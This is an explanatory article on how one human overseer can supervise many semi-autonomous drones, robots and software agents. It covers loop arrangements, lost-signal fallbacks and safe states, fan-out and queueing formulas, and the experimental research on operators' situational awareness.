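# One human overseeing many semi-autonomous AI agents, and fallback procedures for lost signals

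## What it means for one person to supervise many agents

A semi-autonomous agent is a robot, vehicle or software system that acts on its own for a time but sometimes needs a human decision. One person, the overseer, can supervise many agents at once and can direct, correct or stop them. Companies run delivery drones and driverless taxis this way, and people who use AI programs for office work or coding often have several running together. This works only if the agents need little attention and behave acceptably when nobody answers them.

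### One pilot and a fleet of drones

Pilots at Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, supervise its flights from offices. Blanks described their work in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. Software plans each route, the drone flies it, and the system checks its own health and flags faults. The pilots have no joystick or camera feed. They monitor the flights' progress, the weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts. When a drone needs physical handling, such as repositioning on its charging pad, a ground worker in the service area does it.

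*GURU* (2026), a paper on AI systems for engineering and operations, notes that US rules ordinarily let a person fly only one small drone at a time. Operators need special permission to fly more. In *Wing Drone Delivery*, Raju (2026) gave Wing's ratios as 32 aircraft per pilot under the US rules for air carriers, 100 under the rules for small drones, and 50 in Australia. Zipline (2026), another drone delivery company, also lists an approval for 100.

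The pilot's work consists of short cycles, each starting with a report and ending with an action. UPS Flight Forward, the drone airline of the parcel company UPS, described one such cycle in its petition to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, for *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023). The company planned to start with one drone per pilot, so the case shows how a cycle works but not how many drones a pilot can manage.

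A ground radar monitors the airspace around the drone's route. When it detects a crewed aircraft, a blue icon appears on the pilot's display. The icon turns white once the aircraft enters the zone where the radar tracks it and seems likely to continue into an inner alert zone. Inside the alert zone, if the software projects that the two aircraft will stay at least 250 feet apart vertically or 2,000 feet apart horizontally, the icon turns yellow, the pilot hears "caution, caution", and the pilot decides whether to act. If the software projects that they will come closer, the icon turns red, the pilot hears "warning, warning", and the pilot must act. The pilot has four commands: Hold, Reverse Course, Resume and Emergency Land. The drone carries out the manoeuvre by itself, and after a Hold the pilot can send Resume when the other aircraft has gone.

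In this example the report comes from a radar, but most of what a pilot knows about a drone comes from the drone itself. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025), which permits Wing's 100-drone operations, requires the ground station to show each drone's altitude, position, direction, speed and battery condition in real time, along with the strength of the command link and the state of the navigation signal. With a hundred drones in the air, many such cycles can be open at once, and all of them depend on one person's judgement.

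This division of work goes back to Thomas Sheridan's research on supervisory control. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed operating machines on the moon despite the signal delay by having a remote unit make limited decisions of its own under supervision from home base. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan later compared this arrangement to a boss directing a subordinate, who takes instructions and reports progress and difficulties. He also noted that one control station could supervise many machines.

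### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, the agent waits for human approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a human watches and can intervene. In fully autonomous operation, the human is out of the loop. People may set the goals beforehand and read the records afterwards, but nobody can intervene while the agent acts.

Baum and Laux, in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), treat being in the loop and being on the loop as different in kind. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarizes their argument: a process with a human in the loop can't produce output without that person, while a human on the loop is outside the normal chain of events but can prevent, change or override its output.

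In the earlier example of a drone and an approaching aircraft, what happens at the yellow alert depends on the pilot's role. With the pilot in the loop, the drone would stop and hover until the pilot approved the rest of the flight. With the pilot on the loop, the drone flies on unless the pilot sends a command, which is how UPS Flight Forward set up its yellow stage. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* describes a similar role, in which pilots can override a drone's flight path if the weather turns or another aircraft enters the airspace. With the pilot out of the loop, software would spot the aircraft and move the drone, and a person might learn of it from a log. Wing already has US approval for automated detection and avoidance, according to Raju, so software can do this even when a pilot is still watching the flight.

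The two arrangements differ when the pilot doesn't respond. A drone that needs approval stays where it is while its battery runs down, whereas one that needs no approval keeps going, towards the other aircraft if the projection was wrong. The designer therefore decides, long before the pilot comes on shift, whether a drone should wait or continue when it hears nothing.

Approval also takes some of the overseer's time for every action. If each ten-minute delivery needed one thirty-second approval, twenty drones would take up all of a pilot's time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest form, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. On-the-loop control is faster but relies on vigilance, which fades. The same work adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance.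 That person can cover far more agents but notices harm to an individual late. The work recommends combining these arrangements according to the stakes and reserving approval for the decisions that matter most.

People sometimes use these terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback helps train the model. A company that says it keeps a human in the loop may mean any of these, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone whether its agents wait for a human to answer.

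### Signals, fallbacks and safe states

Span of control is the number of agents one overseer supervises. *Lessons Learned*, from NASA's Human Autonomy Teaming Lab, expresses it as m:N, where m is the number of supervising pilots and N is the number of aircraft. Such ratios leave out other people who share the work. For example, the FAA waiver that lets one Wing pilot oversee 100 drones also requires enough visual observers to continuously watch the surrounding airspace. The waiver also excludes paid delivery beyond the pilot's sight, so the 100-drone figure does not describe Wing's ordinary US customer flights.

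A primary signal is the input an agent normally relies on to act, such as a command link, a satellite position fix, a traffic light or a human approval. A fallback is what the agent does when a primary signal fails. If a Wing drone under the waiver loses its command link, it must immediately follow a predetermined route to regain the link. If that does not work, it must carry out the loss-of-control procedure from Wing's application. If a failure of the main flight management computer cuts the link to UPS Flight Forward's drone, the Matternet M2, for longer than a set time, the drone lands at the nearest alternate landing area. It also has a parachute, with a separate battery, that opens automatically when the drone can no longer stay within safe flight limits.

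These fallbacks all aim for a safe state, a condition the agent can reach and hold without causing unacceptable harm. A hovering drone is safe only while its battery lasts, whereas a drone on the ground in a clear area can wait for hours. The alternative to stopping is degraded operation, in which the agent continues with reduced speed, scope or authority after part of the system has failed. For example, a drone that has lost one of its two satellite receivers might finish its current delivery and accept no more.

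Most of what is known about supervising many agents comes from uncrewed aircraft and robots, automated vehicles, and software agents, and a safe state is different in each setting. An aircraft cannot stay where it is for long and has to come down somewhere. An automated car can stop, and engineers call the stable stopped condition it should reach a minimal risk condition, but a stopped car may block the road. A software agent can often pause without falling or blocking anything, but nobody can inspect its plan in advance. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes systems that execute a policy fixed at design time from agents that generate a course of action as they go. An engineer can examine a fixed list of drone manoeuvres before the first flight, but a software agent may combine its tools in ways no one foresaw, and it may already have taken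 an irreversible step before it pauses.

### Four things that can fail

The agent itself can fail, through a dead motor or a software fault. The remedy then has to be built into the agent or the design of the fleet. The FAA waiver requires each of Wing's drones to have an independent flight termination system that brings the drone down inside the operating area if command and control fails. It also requires that the failure of one system not interfere with any other drone.

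The link between pilot and drone can fail even when the drone is working properly and the pilot is paying attention. Duplicate connections reduce this risk. UPS Flight Forward planned a fibre line for its control centre, with cable broadband and a cellular connection as backups. It also planned a backup control station to which the pilot could transfer a drone if the main system failed.

Outside signals can also fail, such as satellite positioning, a weather report, the radar picture or, for a car, a traffic light. The pilot can still send commands, but the pilot or the drone lacks information it needs or has false information. The link and outside signals can also fail at the same time. *GURU* cites trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, some of them with communications offline and satellite positioning unavailable.

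The fourth possible failure is a lapse in the overseer's attention. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, had six Wing pilots supervise simulated deliveries around Dallas, with as many as 96 drones in the air. Near the end of each hour-long trial, about two minutes into a ten-minute task, the weather report on the pilots' screens changed to conditions in which they should have paused operations. A few pilots had still not paused when the experimenters questioned them at four and a half and at eight minutes, probably because they had not noticed the change. Wing's live weather tools could not display invented weather, so the experimenters had put the report on a slide, which may have made the change easier to miss. Every machine was working properly at the time, so a fault detector on the drone would have found nothing wrong.

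These failures need different fixes, such as a second radio for a broken radio and a better alarm for a distracted pilot. But a drone waiting for an answer may be unable to tell which failure has occurred, since no command arrives in either case, so its fallback has to be acceptable for both.

### Why supervision and fallback are one design problem

An agent that asks a human when it is unsure is using the human as its fallback. This is often sensible, but the human's answer then becomes a primary signal, which can be late or missing like any other, so the designer has to decide what the agent does while it waits. Every agent in the fleet also shares this fallback. Foster points out that a person can follow one software agent in detail but not hundreds, so attention becomes scarce, and the rules for when an agent should stop and ask must balance the burden of interrupting someone against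 the risk of acting alone.

Good fallbacks also let one person supervise more agents. An agent that has them can go longer without attention, which frees the overseer for other agents and raises the fan-out, the estimated number of agents one person can keep working effectively. Ferrell and Sheridan applied this reasoning to their moon machine, which needed some judgement of its own because help from Earth would come late. Regulators reason in a similar way. The FAA waiver that lets one pilot run a hundred drones also requires the lost-link procedure, the flight termination system, alerts for degraded performance, and automatic emergency actions such as returning home or holding position.

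Adams and colleagues go further and doubt that the ratio of people to drones is the main concern if the aircraft respond to surprises predictably and without human help. In their trials, the pilots' estimated workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between about 30 drones and an average of 76. The trials used only six pilots, all from Wing, in a simulator, so they are weak evidence for a general rule. In DARPA field studies that *GURU* describes, one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, and the measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. The workloads differed even though the numbers of machines were of the same order, which suggests that something besides the count matters, probably including how much each machine can handle alone.

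Better fallbacks also have drawbacks for the overseer. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, list the supervisor's five functions in Sheridan's account as planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up, because attention drifts and the supervisor gets used to oddities. They conclude that as automation grows, more of the useful work of supervision shifts to giving instructions beforehand and reviewing afterwards. A pilot whose drones almost never need help may also have weaker situational awareness (the grasp of what the agents are doing and what comes next) when one does need it. If a company responds to good fallbacks by giving that pilot more drones, each added drone is another that can need the pilot's help when its fallbacks do not fit the situation.

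## How many agents one person can handle

Before a company gives a pilot more drones, it can use two durations to estimate how many the pilot has time to oversee. Neglect time (NT) is how long the overseer can leave an agent alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the overseer then needs to restore acceptable performance. This time includes working out what is wrong, deciding what to do and, for software agents, reading the work they hand over.

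### Deriving fan-out

Suppose a pilot has just finished helping a drone that will now fly acceptably for 300 seconds. Every other drone in the fleet needs 30 seconds of help at a time. The pilot can help ten of them before the original drone needs attention again, so the fleet can have eleven drones. In general:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reached the same result through the share of the overseer's time that each robot takes. Each robot's cycle lasts NT + IT and occupies the overseer for IT, so its share is IT / (NT + IT). For the drones this is 30/330, or one eleventh, so eleven drones fill the pilot's time. The driver of an ordinary car can hardly look away, so the car's share is close to one and one person can't drive two cars at once.

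Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, since a robot gets stuck sooner among dense obstacles than in the open. A longer neglect time isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle, so its overseer can ignore it for longer, but it also gets less done. A robot that took orders written in formal logic might work alone for a long time, but each order could take so much effort to write that the robot would need more attention overall.

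### Measuring fan-out with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used a variant of the formula with activity time (AT), which is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command:

fan-out = AT / IT

A robot may keep working while the overseer attends to it, so activity time is neglect time plus any interaction time during which the robot works. If it works throughout the interaction, AT equals NT + IT, and the variant gives the same answer as NT / IT + 1. If it stands idle while receiving instructions, AT equals NT and the answer is one lower, which is ten instead of eleven for the drones above.

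Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by putting a robot in a random place, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it got there or got stuck. These times were much longer than those they saw when people used the robots. People redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, and they set nearby goals because they didn't trust it with distant ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, the time from one command until the robot stopped progressing or received another, because it was easier to record during real use.

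In the experiment, people steered simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to keep busy. Fan-out was the average number of robots active at once. Early volunteers made little effort, so Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes, in which eight people each ran eight mazes. All the robots had the same controls but differed in ability. A simple robot stopped at the first obstacle, a bouncing robot tried to slide past it, and a planning robot worked out a path around any obstacle within its sensor range.

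| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles and a low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

One person could manage about five planning robots in a dense maze and nine in a sparser one. When a low-resolution screen forced people to scroll around the maze, the number fell to about four. A limit measured in one environment with one interface is therefore a poor guide to the limit in a different environment or with a different interface.

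Interaction time happens largely in the overseer's head, so Olsen and Wood could not time it directly and instead divided activity time by fan-out. All the robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, the result should be the same for every kind of robot. On the full-size screen, the results matched within statistical error. This supports the formula indirectly, but other results fit less well. When the bouncing robots ran more slowly, people could keep more of them active (4.44 rather than 1.62), but the calculated interaction effort per robot also rose, from 2.53 to 3.51. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the extra work of watching more robots, choosing which to help, and remembering what each was doing. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, so a value measured with a few agents will underestimate the effort of overseeing a large fleet.

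### Adding the time agents spend waiting

Both formulas assume that the overseer turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) has two parts. An agent waits in a queue while the overseer is busy with another agent, and it also waits when the overseer is free but hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell call the second part waiting due to a loss of situation awareness. Interaction time (IT) already includes any delay that occurs while the overseer is working on the agent's problem.

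With an NT of 300 seconds and an IT of 30 seconds, the original formula gives 11 agents. If each agent also waits 60 seconds, the corrected formula gives 300/90 + 1 = 4.3, or about four agents.

That is a fall of 61%, and Cummings and Mitchell found falls of similar size in an experiment. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. They did this in two half-hour sessions, with seven events that forced a change of plan in the calmer session and 13 in the busier one. The participants worked with one of four versions of the planning software:

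- a table of times and targets;
- a graphical timeline;
- a timeline with suggestions for spreading out busy periods;
- a timeline with software that armed and fired by itself unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

Including the measured waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% with the version that acted by itself and by up to 67% with the others. Lost awareness, meaning that the person hadn't noticed a problem, accounted for 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one, far more than queueing. The people who received suggestions struggled most. They kept adjusting the schedule in response to the suggestions and overlooked aircraft that needed attention. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the four is uncertain, but unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in both sessions.

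### Utilisation and the queue

The corrected formula needs a waiting time, but waiting itself depends on how many agents there are. Queueing theory supplies the connection. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the overseer's time that requests take up:

ρ = request rate × handling time

If a fleet sends one request every 90 seconds and each takes 30 seconds to handle, ρ is one third. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) uses the same ratio to estimate how many remote operators a fleet of automated cars needs.

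Let s be the average handling time and W the average wait. Each request spends W + s in the system, so a new one finds, on average, the request rate times (W + s) others ahead of it, counting the one in progress. Each of those takes s to clear. Therefore W = ρ(W + s), which rearranges to:

W = ρs / (1 − ρ)

When s is 30 seconds, the average wait is 15 seconds at one-third utilisation and 270 seconds at 90%. Agents wait 18 times as long when the overseer is 2.7 times as busy, because a nearly full schedule has few gaps in which a backlog can clear.

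The formula assumes that one overseer handles requests in the order they arrive. It also assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that handling times vary widely around their average, following an exponential distribution. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long. Finally, the formula assumes an unlimited supply of requests, so a long queue does not slow new arrivals. In a real fleet, an agent already waiting sends no new requests, which shortens the queue, especially when the fleet is small.

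A standard version of the model allows for this. For agents with an NT of 300 seconds and an average handling time of 30 seconds, which do no work while they wait or receive help, it gives these results:

| Agents | Overseer's utilisation | Average wait | Agents working, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 10 s | 3.5 |
| 8 | 66% | 33 s | 6.6 |
| 11 | 84% | 64 s | 8.4 |
| 15 | 96% | 137 s | 9.6 |

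The simple formula gives a fan-out of 11 agents. With that many, each agent would wait about a minute for help even if the overseer never overlooked anything. Going from 11 agents to 15 adds only about one working agent, and a fleet of this kind can never have more than ten working on average.

The corrected formula counts an agent's wait as if it used up the overseer's time, but the table shows that an overseer with four of these agents is busy only about a third of the time. The formula's answer of four is therefore better understood as a cautious fleet size than as the most agents the overseer could attend to. Cummings and Mitchell offer it as a conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction. The right amount of caution depends on the consequences of a wait. In one minute, a parked robot loses a minute of work, but an aircraft flying towards a threat may be lost. Cummings and Mitchell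 also cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time, which in this example would mean stopping at about eight agents.

Waiting for human support can cancel the benefit of using robots. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulated robots working alongside human porters. Going from one robot to four raised the daily demand for human support from about 29 minutes to between 96 and 100. With two robots, the average wait for support was about two or three minutes, depending on how the controller assigned the work. Every robot fleet in the comparison delivered late more often than the porters did by themselves, mainly because the robots needed human support and had to queue for it.

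### Uneven demand and the order of service

Agents can wait a long time for help even if their operator is idle most of the time. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on teaching robots by remote control, used measurements from one robot to estimate that ten robots would occupy a shared operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once. Requests often arrive together because agents in the same place run into the same problem. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw and Hampshire, 2019) analysed how to staff a remote support centre for driverless vehicles, where requests can come in batches. A robotaxi company therefore can't set its staffing ratio from average demand alone.

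Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, consider one person supervising three cars that drive themselves well except at traffic circles, where each needs the person's full attention. If the cars cannot stop, no two can be in a circle at the same time, even if the person is idle for the rest of the trip. When the cars control their own speed, a planner can space them so that their times in the circles never overlap. Finding the best spacing becomes very hard as fleets grow and routes differ, but a computer can still check every possibility for about five cars. Other traffic can disrupt the spacing, and then the only safe plan is to send the cars one at a time. If the cars can pull over, the problem almost disappears, because a car can wait before the circle until the person is free.

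Interventions can also be long. Nickerson and Skiena cite an earlier study of remote driving in which the average intervention took 161 seconds. Even with five minutes of neglect time, that interaction time gives a fan-out of less than three.

The order in which the overseer takes requests also affects total downtime. Suppose two robots stop at the same moment, and one needs 10 minutes of help and the other 5. If the overseer starts with the longer job, the robots are out of action for 10 and 15 minutes, a total of 25. Starting with the shorter job makes it 5 and 15, a total of 20. Mau and Dolan's *Scheduling to Minimize Downtime in Human-Multirobot Supervisory Control* turns this into a rule that favours short jobs but also accounts for when each request arrived.

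They tested the rule in a simulation of 25 robots with a neglect time of 180 time units and jobs of about 5, 25 or 45 units. The average job took 25 units, so dividing neglect time by job time gives an estimate of 7.2 robots helped per neglect period. The simulated overseer helped 6.6 robots when taking jobs in order of arrival and 11.1 when using the new rule. A later paper, *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* (Mau and Dolan, 2007), concluded that fan-out is a lower bound on the largest practical team when job lengths vary or the robots differ.

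This seems to contradict Cummings and Mitchell, who treat the same formula as an upper limit, but the two pairs make different assumptions. Mau and Dolan's overseer follows the list and never overlooks a robot, and each robot accurately reports how long its job will take. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, real people overlooked aircraft, which was the main source of delay. Mau and Dolan's higher count also comes partly from leaving long jobs until later, and they acknowledge that a long job may wait a very long time when the queue is full. That could be acceptable for a robot collecting soil samples but not for a drone with a low battery, so a real queue would also need to rank requests by urgency.

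In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) tested the idea with human operators. They compared an open queue, service in order of arrival, and service with the shortest job first. Shortest-first matched the best result on every measure except the number of victims the operators missed in the search, where order of arrival did best and the open queue did worst. People seem able to follow a computer's ordering.

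### Dependent agents and mixed fleets

So far each agent has had its own job. If two robots push a box together and one stops, the box turns or stalls, and the other robot's work is wasted. The overseer then has to attend to both robots in quick succession. Coordination demand measures this as the share of an agent's neglect time that the overseer must spend on the agents working with it.

Coordination demand is zero for independent agents. If the overseer must spend 90 of an agent's 300 seconds of neglect time on its partners, coordination demand is 0.3, and 210 seconds remain for unrelated agents. If each of those needs 30 seconds, the overseer can handle seven of them instead of ten. Coordination demand reaches one when the overseer steers both box-pushing robots by hand, which leaves no time for anything else. Designers can lower coordination demand by letting agents coordinate by themselves,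 for example by having one robot follow another without instructions.

The reliable way to size a mixed fleet is to add up the share of the overseer's time that each agent takes, because averages across unlike agents can be badly wrong. Suppose a fleet has three drones with an NT of 300 seconds and two ground robots with an NT of 60 seconds, all with an IT of 30 seconds. Each drone takes one eleventh of the overseer's time and each ground robot takes a third, so the five together take 94%. Using the average NT of 204 seconds instead gives a fan-out of almost eight, which wrongly suggests there is room for two or three more agents. The total should also leave some slack for waiting and for the time the overseer needs to reorient after switching between agents.

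### The largest team and the best team

The largest team an overseer can keep going may not be the one that does the best work. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, divided the performance of a team into three parts:

- interaction efficiency: how quickly and how well the overseer's help improves a robot's work;
- neglect efficiency: how well a robot works when left alone;
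- attention allocation efficiency: how well the overseer chooses which robot to help next.

The simple fan-out formula includes interaction and neglect but leaves out the overseer's choices. Crandall and Cummings measured all three with twelve people, who used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside when the maze "blew up" after eight minutes.

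The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, though many of their objects were deeper in the maze, and they lost more robots than smaller teams. The time people needed for each interaction hardly changed with team size, but with more robots they less often chose the right one to help. The best teams had between four and six robots. Crandall and Cummings note that the best size depends on how much a robot is worth compared with an object, so an operator with expensive robots and cheap cargo should prefer a smaller team.

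In the same study, none of four published methods consistently predicted the best team size from measurements at one size. Neglect time was much longer in large teams because people with eight robots let them run, while people with two kept adjusting their routes. Robots in large teams also had farther to go. The formula NT / IT + 1 therefore gave a higher answer the more robots a person already had, and it was about right only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. The version with waiting times gave steadier answers, but they were too low. A company that times its pilots with two drones and uses the results to calculate a limit for a fleet of twenty is relying on a neglect time that will change as the fleet grows.

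*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when testing its mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings. The paper predicted a fan-out of 10.6 from an activity time of 263 seconds and an average interaction time of 24.8 seconds. Six experienced pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each, and the average drone covered 39.6, 38.2 and 32.1 inspection points. Most of the drop came after ten drones, near the predicted limit, but the fleet's total still rose from about 380 points with 10 drones to about 480 with 15. The buildings had only 532 points, so the largest fleet may also have been running out of points to inspect. The pilots reported a heavier workload as the fleet grew. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic for actual flights, and one said he would fly fifteen only in a simulator.

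Fifteen drones was the best of the three sizes for total output, but the worst for output per drone and for the pilots' sense of safety. The formula can indicate roughly where the overseer's attention runs short, but the operator still has to decide how much lost awareness to accept for the extra output.

Leaving the overseer with time to spare can reduce that loss. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs, using simulated robots to find bombs and, in half the trials, mines. People in pairs each kept over 35% fewer robots active than people working alone. In the trials with mines, people in pairs reported less mental effort and answered 42% more of the questions that a simulated commander sent them as a side task.

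The pairs got less than twice as much done as lone operators, finding about seven bombs compared with five, and about 30 mines compared with 28. Whetten and colleagues attribute this to the task. The simulated site had only five buildings to search, and once the mines around the entrances were gone, the rest were scattered and hard to find, which left little for a second operator to do.

In one simulation, an overseer with free time could return to a robot early and raise its performance above the acceptable minimum. Total output was highest when the overseer managed only half the maximum number of robots. Two overseers with five robots each outperformed one overseer with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the time the pair spent communicating. This result depends on the assumption that extra attention improves a robot's performance, so it does not apply to agents that work just as well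 without it.

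## How the overseer keeps track of what the agents are doing

In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, most of the time agents spent waiting was due to problems the overseer hadn't noticed. Even an overseer with time to spare can fail to help an agent in trouble, either because they are watching a different agent or because they misread what the troubled one is doing.

### Perception, comprehension and projection

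Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, divides situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant information, comprehension is understanding what it means, and projection is anticipating what will happen next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) adds that the three together lead to a decision and an action, which changes the situation and gives the person something new to perceive.

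Suppose one person watches ten delivery vehicles on a map:

- Perception: the overseer sees that vehicle 7 has stopped and that its battery is at 18%.
- Comprehension: the camera shows a lorry blocking the lane. The vehicle has 25 minutes of driving left and uses one percentage point of battery per minute, so it can't finish its route.
- Projection: vehicles 8 and 9 will reach the same street within five minutes, stop behind vehicle 7 and block the junction.

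The overseer can fail at any level, and the remedy depends on the level. A brighter icon would help someone who missed that vehicle 7 had stopped, but not someone who saw it stop and assumed it was waiting at a traffic light. Projection is especially hard with ten vehicles, because the overseer has to consider how they will affect one another as well as what each will do.

Some researchers think the three levels oversimplify situation awareness. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, describe a rival model in which people's expectations guide where they look, and what they find changes their expectations. In that model, an overseer who expects trouble from vehicle 7 may keep checking it while vehicle 2 goes off course.

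### Freezing the simulation to test awareness

The best-known test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at unpredictable moments, hides the displays and questions the operator. With the ten vehicles, the experimenter might ask which have stopped, why vehicle 7 stopped, and which will need help in the next five minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation and scores each level separately.

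Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews of measures of awareness. One of these covered 152 studies and found that SAGAT, which freezes the task to ask questions, detected the expected difference in awareness in 85.5% of them. Among the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, the figure was 94%. For a rival method that asks questions while the task continues, it was 64%. Reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb performance. None of the 11 studies checked in one review found any harm, but other reviewers call SAGAT intrusive.

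Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easy but unreliable. Their ratings mostly don't match their scores on factual questions, and seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. So a company that asks its pilots whether they felt in control of twenty drones learns little about what the pilots knew.

Freezing is also limited because it can't be done with a live fleet and because the score depends on the experimenter choosing the right questions. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* warns that earlier attempts to measure awareness in driving may have relied on researchers' assumptions about what drivers need to know.

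### Switching and interruption

Each time overseers turn to a different agent, they have to work out its situation again. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues list the steps for a person who spots a victim in a search robot's camera image. The person selects the robot, finds it on the map, works out which way it and its camera are facing, and estimates the victim's position. They may drive the robot a little to see which way it moves. They must also check whether someone has already marked that victim.

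Choosing which agent to help next seems to help the overseer start working out what the agents are doing. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), 12 people each ran eight simulated vehicles in three modes. In manual mode, they chose which vehicle to help next. In guided mode, the software highlighted suggestions, which they could ignore. In automatic mode, they clicked "Next" and the software chose.

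Each interaction in automatic mode took about 1.6 seconds longer than in an earlier study in which people picked the vehicle themselves. Crandall and Cummings attribute this to the time people needed to understand a vehicle they hadn't picked. An overseer who handles six interactions a minute would lose almost ten seconds of every minute. Scores did not differ significantly between the three modes, but 12 people could be too few to detect a modest difference.

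An interruption also leaves work unfinished, and the overseer later has to remember where it stood. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested whether software should make people move on. They had 48 people work in pairs to find victims with 24 simulated robots. In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots, and in the other half, the partners shared all 24. Each pair completed three 25-minute sessions:

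- with no prompt to switch;
- with a message and a beep after 30 seconds on one robot, which people could ignore;
- with the same prompt, followed five seconds later by a forced switch to a randomly chosen robot.

The 30-second limit was based on earlier research on visual search, which found that the chance of finding a target began to fall after about 26 seconds of looking. Even so, neither kind of prompt changed the number of victims the pairs found or missed.

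The prompts did change how quickly people marked victims when each person had separate robots. After a victim appeared on camera, people took an average of 103.2 seconds to mark the victim on the map with no prompt, 88.0 with the suggestion and 128.6 with the forced switch. Gao and colleagues suggest that the forced switch interrupted unfinished work and that people then needed time to regain awareness. When partners shared the robots, the prompts made no significant difference, perhaps because one partner could deal with a victim while the other was busy.

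The forced switch might have worked better if it had taken people to a robot with a victim in view. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against interrupting people on a timer than against all automatic switching. It also suggests that a prompt should let the overseer finish the current job.

### Watching when little happens

Long quiet periods cause a different problem, because vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare, unpredictable events, declines with time. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies showing that people can't sustain attention efficiently for hours. This is a problem for a company whose vehicles rarely need help, since its overseers will spend most of a shift waiting for something to go wrong.

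Automation complacency is checking a system too seldom because it is usually right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it harms performance. The harm appeared when people had other tasks besides monitoring the automation, as someone who supervises many agents normally does. People who only had to monitor it detected its failures very efficiently, however reliable it was.

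Steady reliability seems to encourage complacency. In a later experiment, six people used automation that was right 87.5% of the time, and six used automation whose accuracy alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Each person completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working for the last 20 minutes of the fourth. People monitored it poorly when its reliability had been constant, but not when it had varied. Putting the automated task in the centre of the screen did not prevent poor monitoring, so people had not simply been looking elsewhere.

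A company can't sensibly make its vehicles worse to keep the overseer alert, and doing so might not work very well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people noticed more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

Boredom and trust may also be separate problems. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, 16 people supervised automation of varying reliability. Their mind wandering turned out to be independent of reliability, contrary to the hypothesis that better automation would increase it. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that warning overseers about an agent's faults may not stop their attention from drifting.

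Checking a reliable agent less often is partly reasonable. If one of ten vehicles causes most of the trouble, an overseer who checks all ten equally often will be slower to catch its problems. But this becomes dangerous if conditions change, for example when snow makes the dependable vehicles fail too, and the overseer still checks them less often.

### Showing only the exceptions

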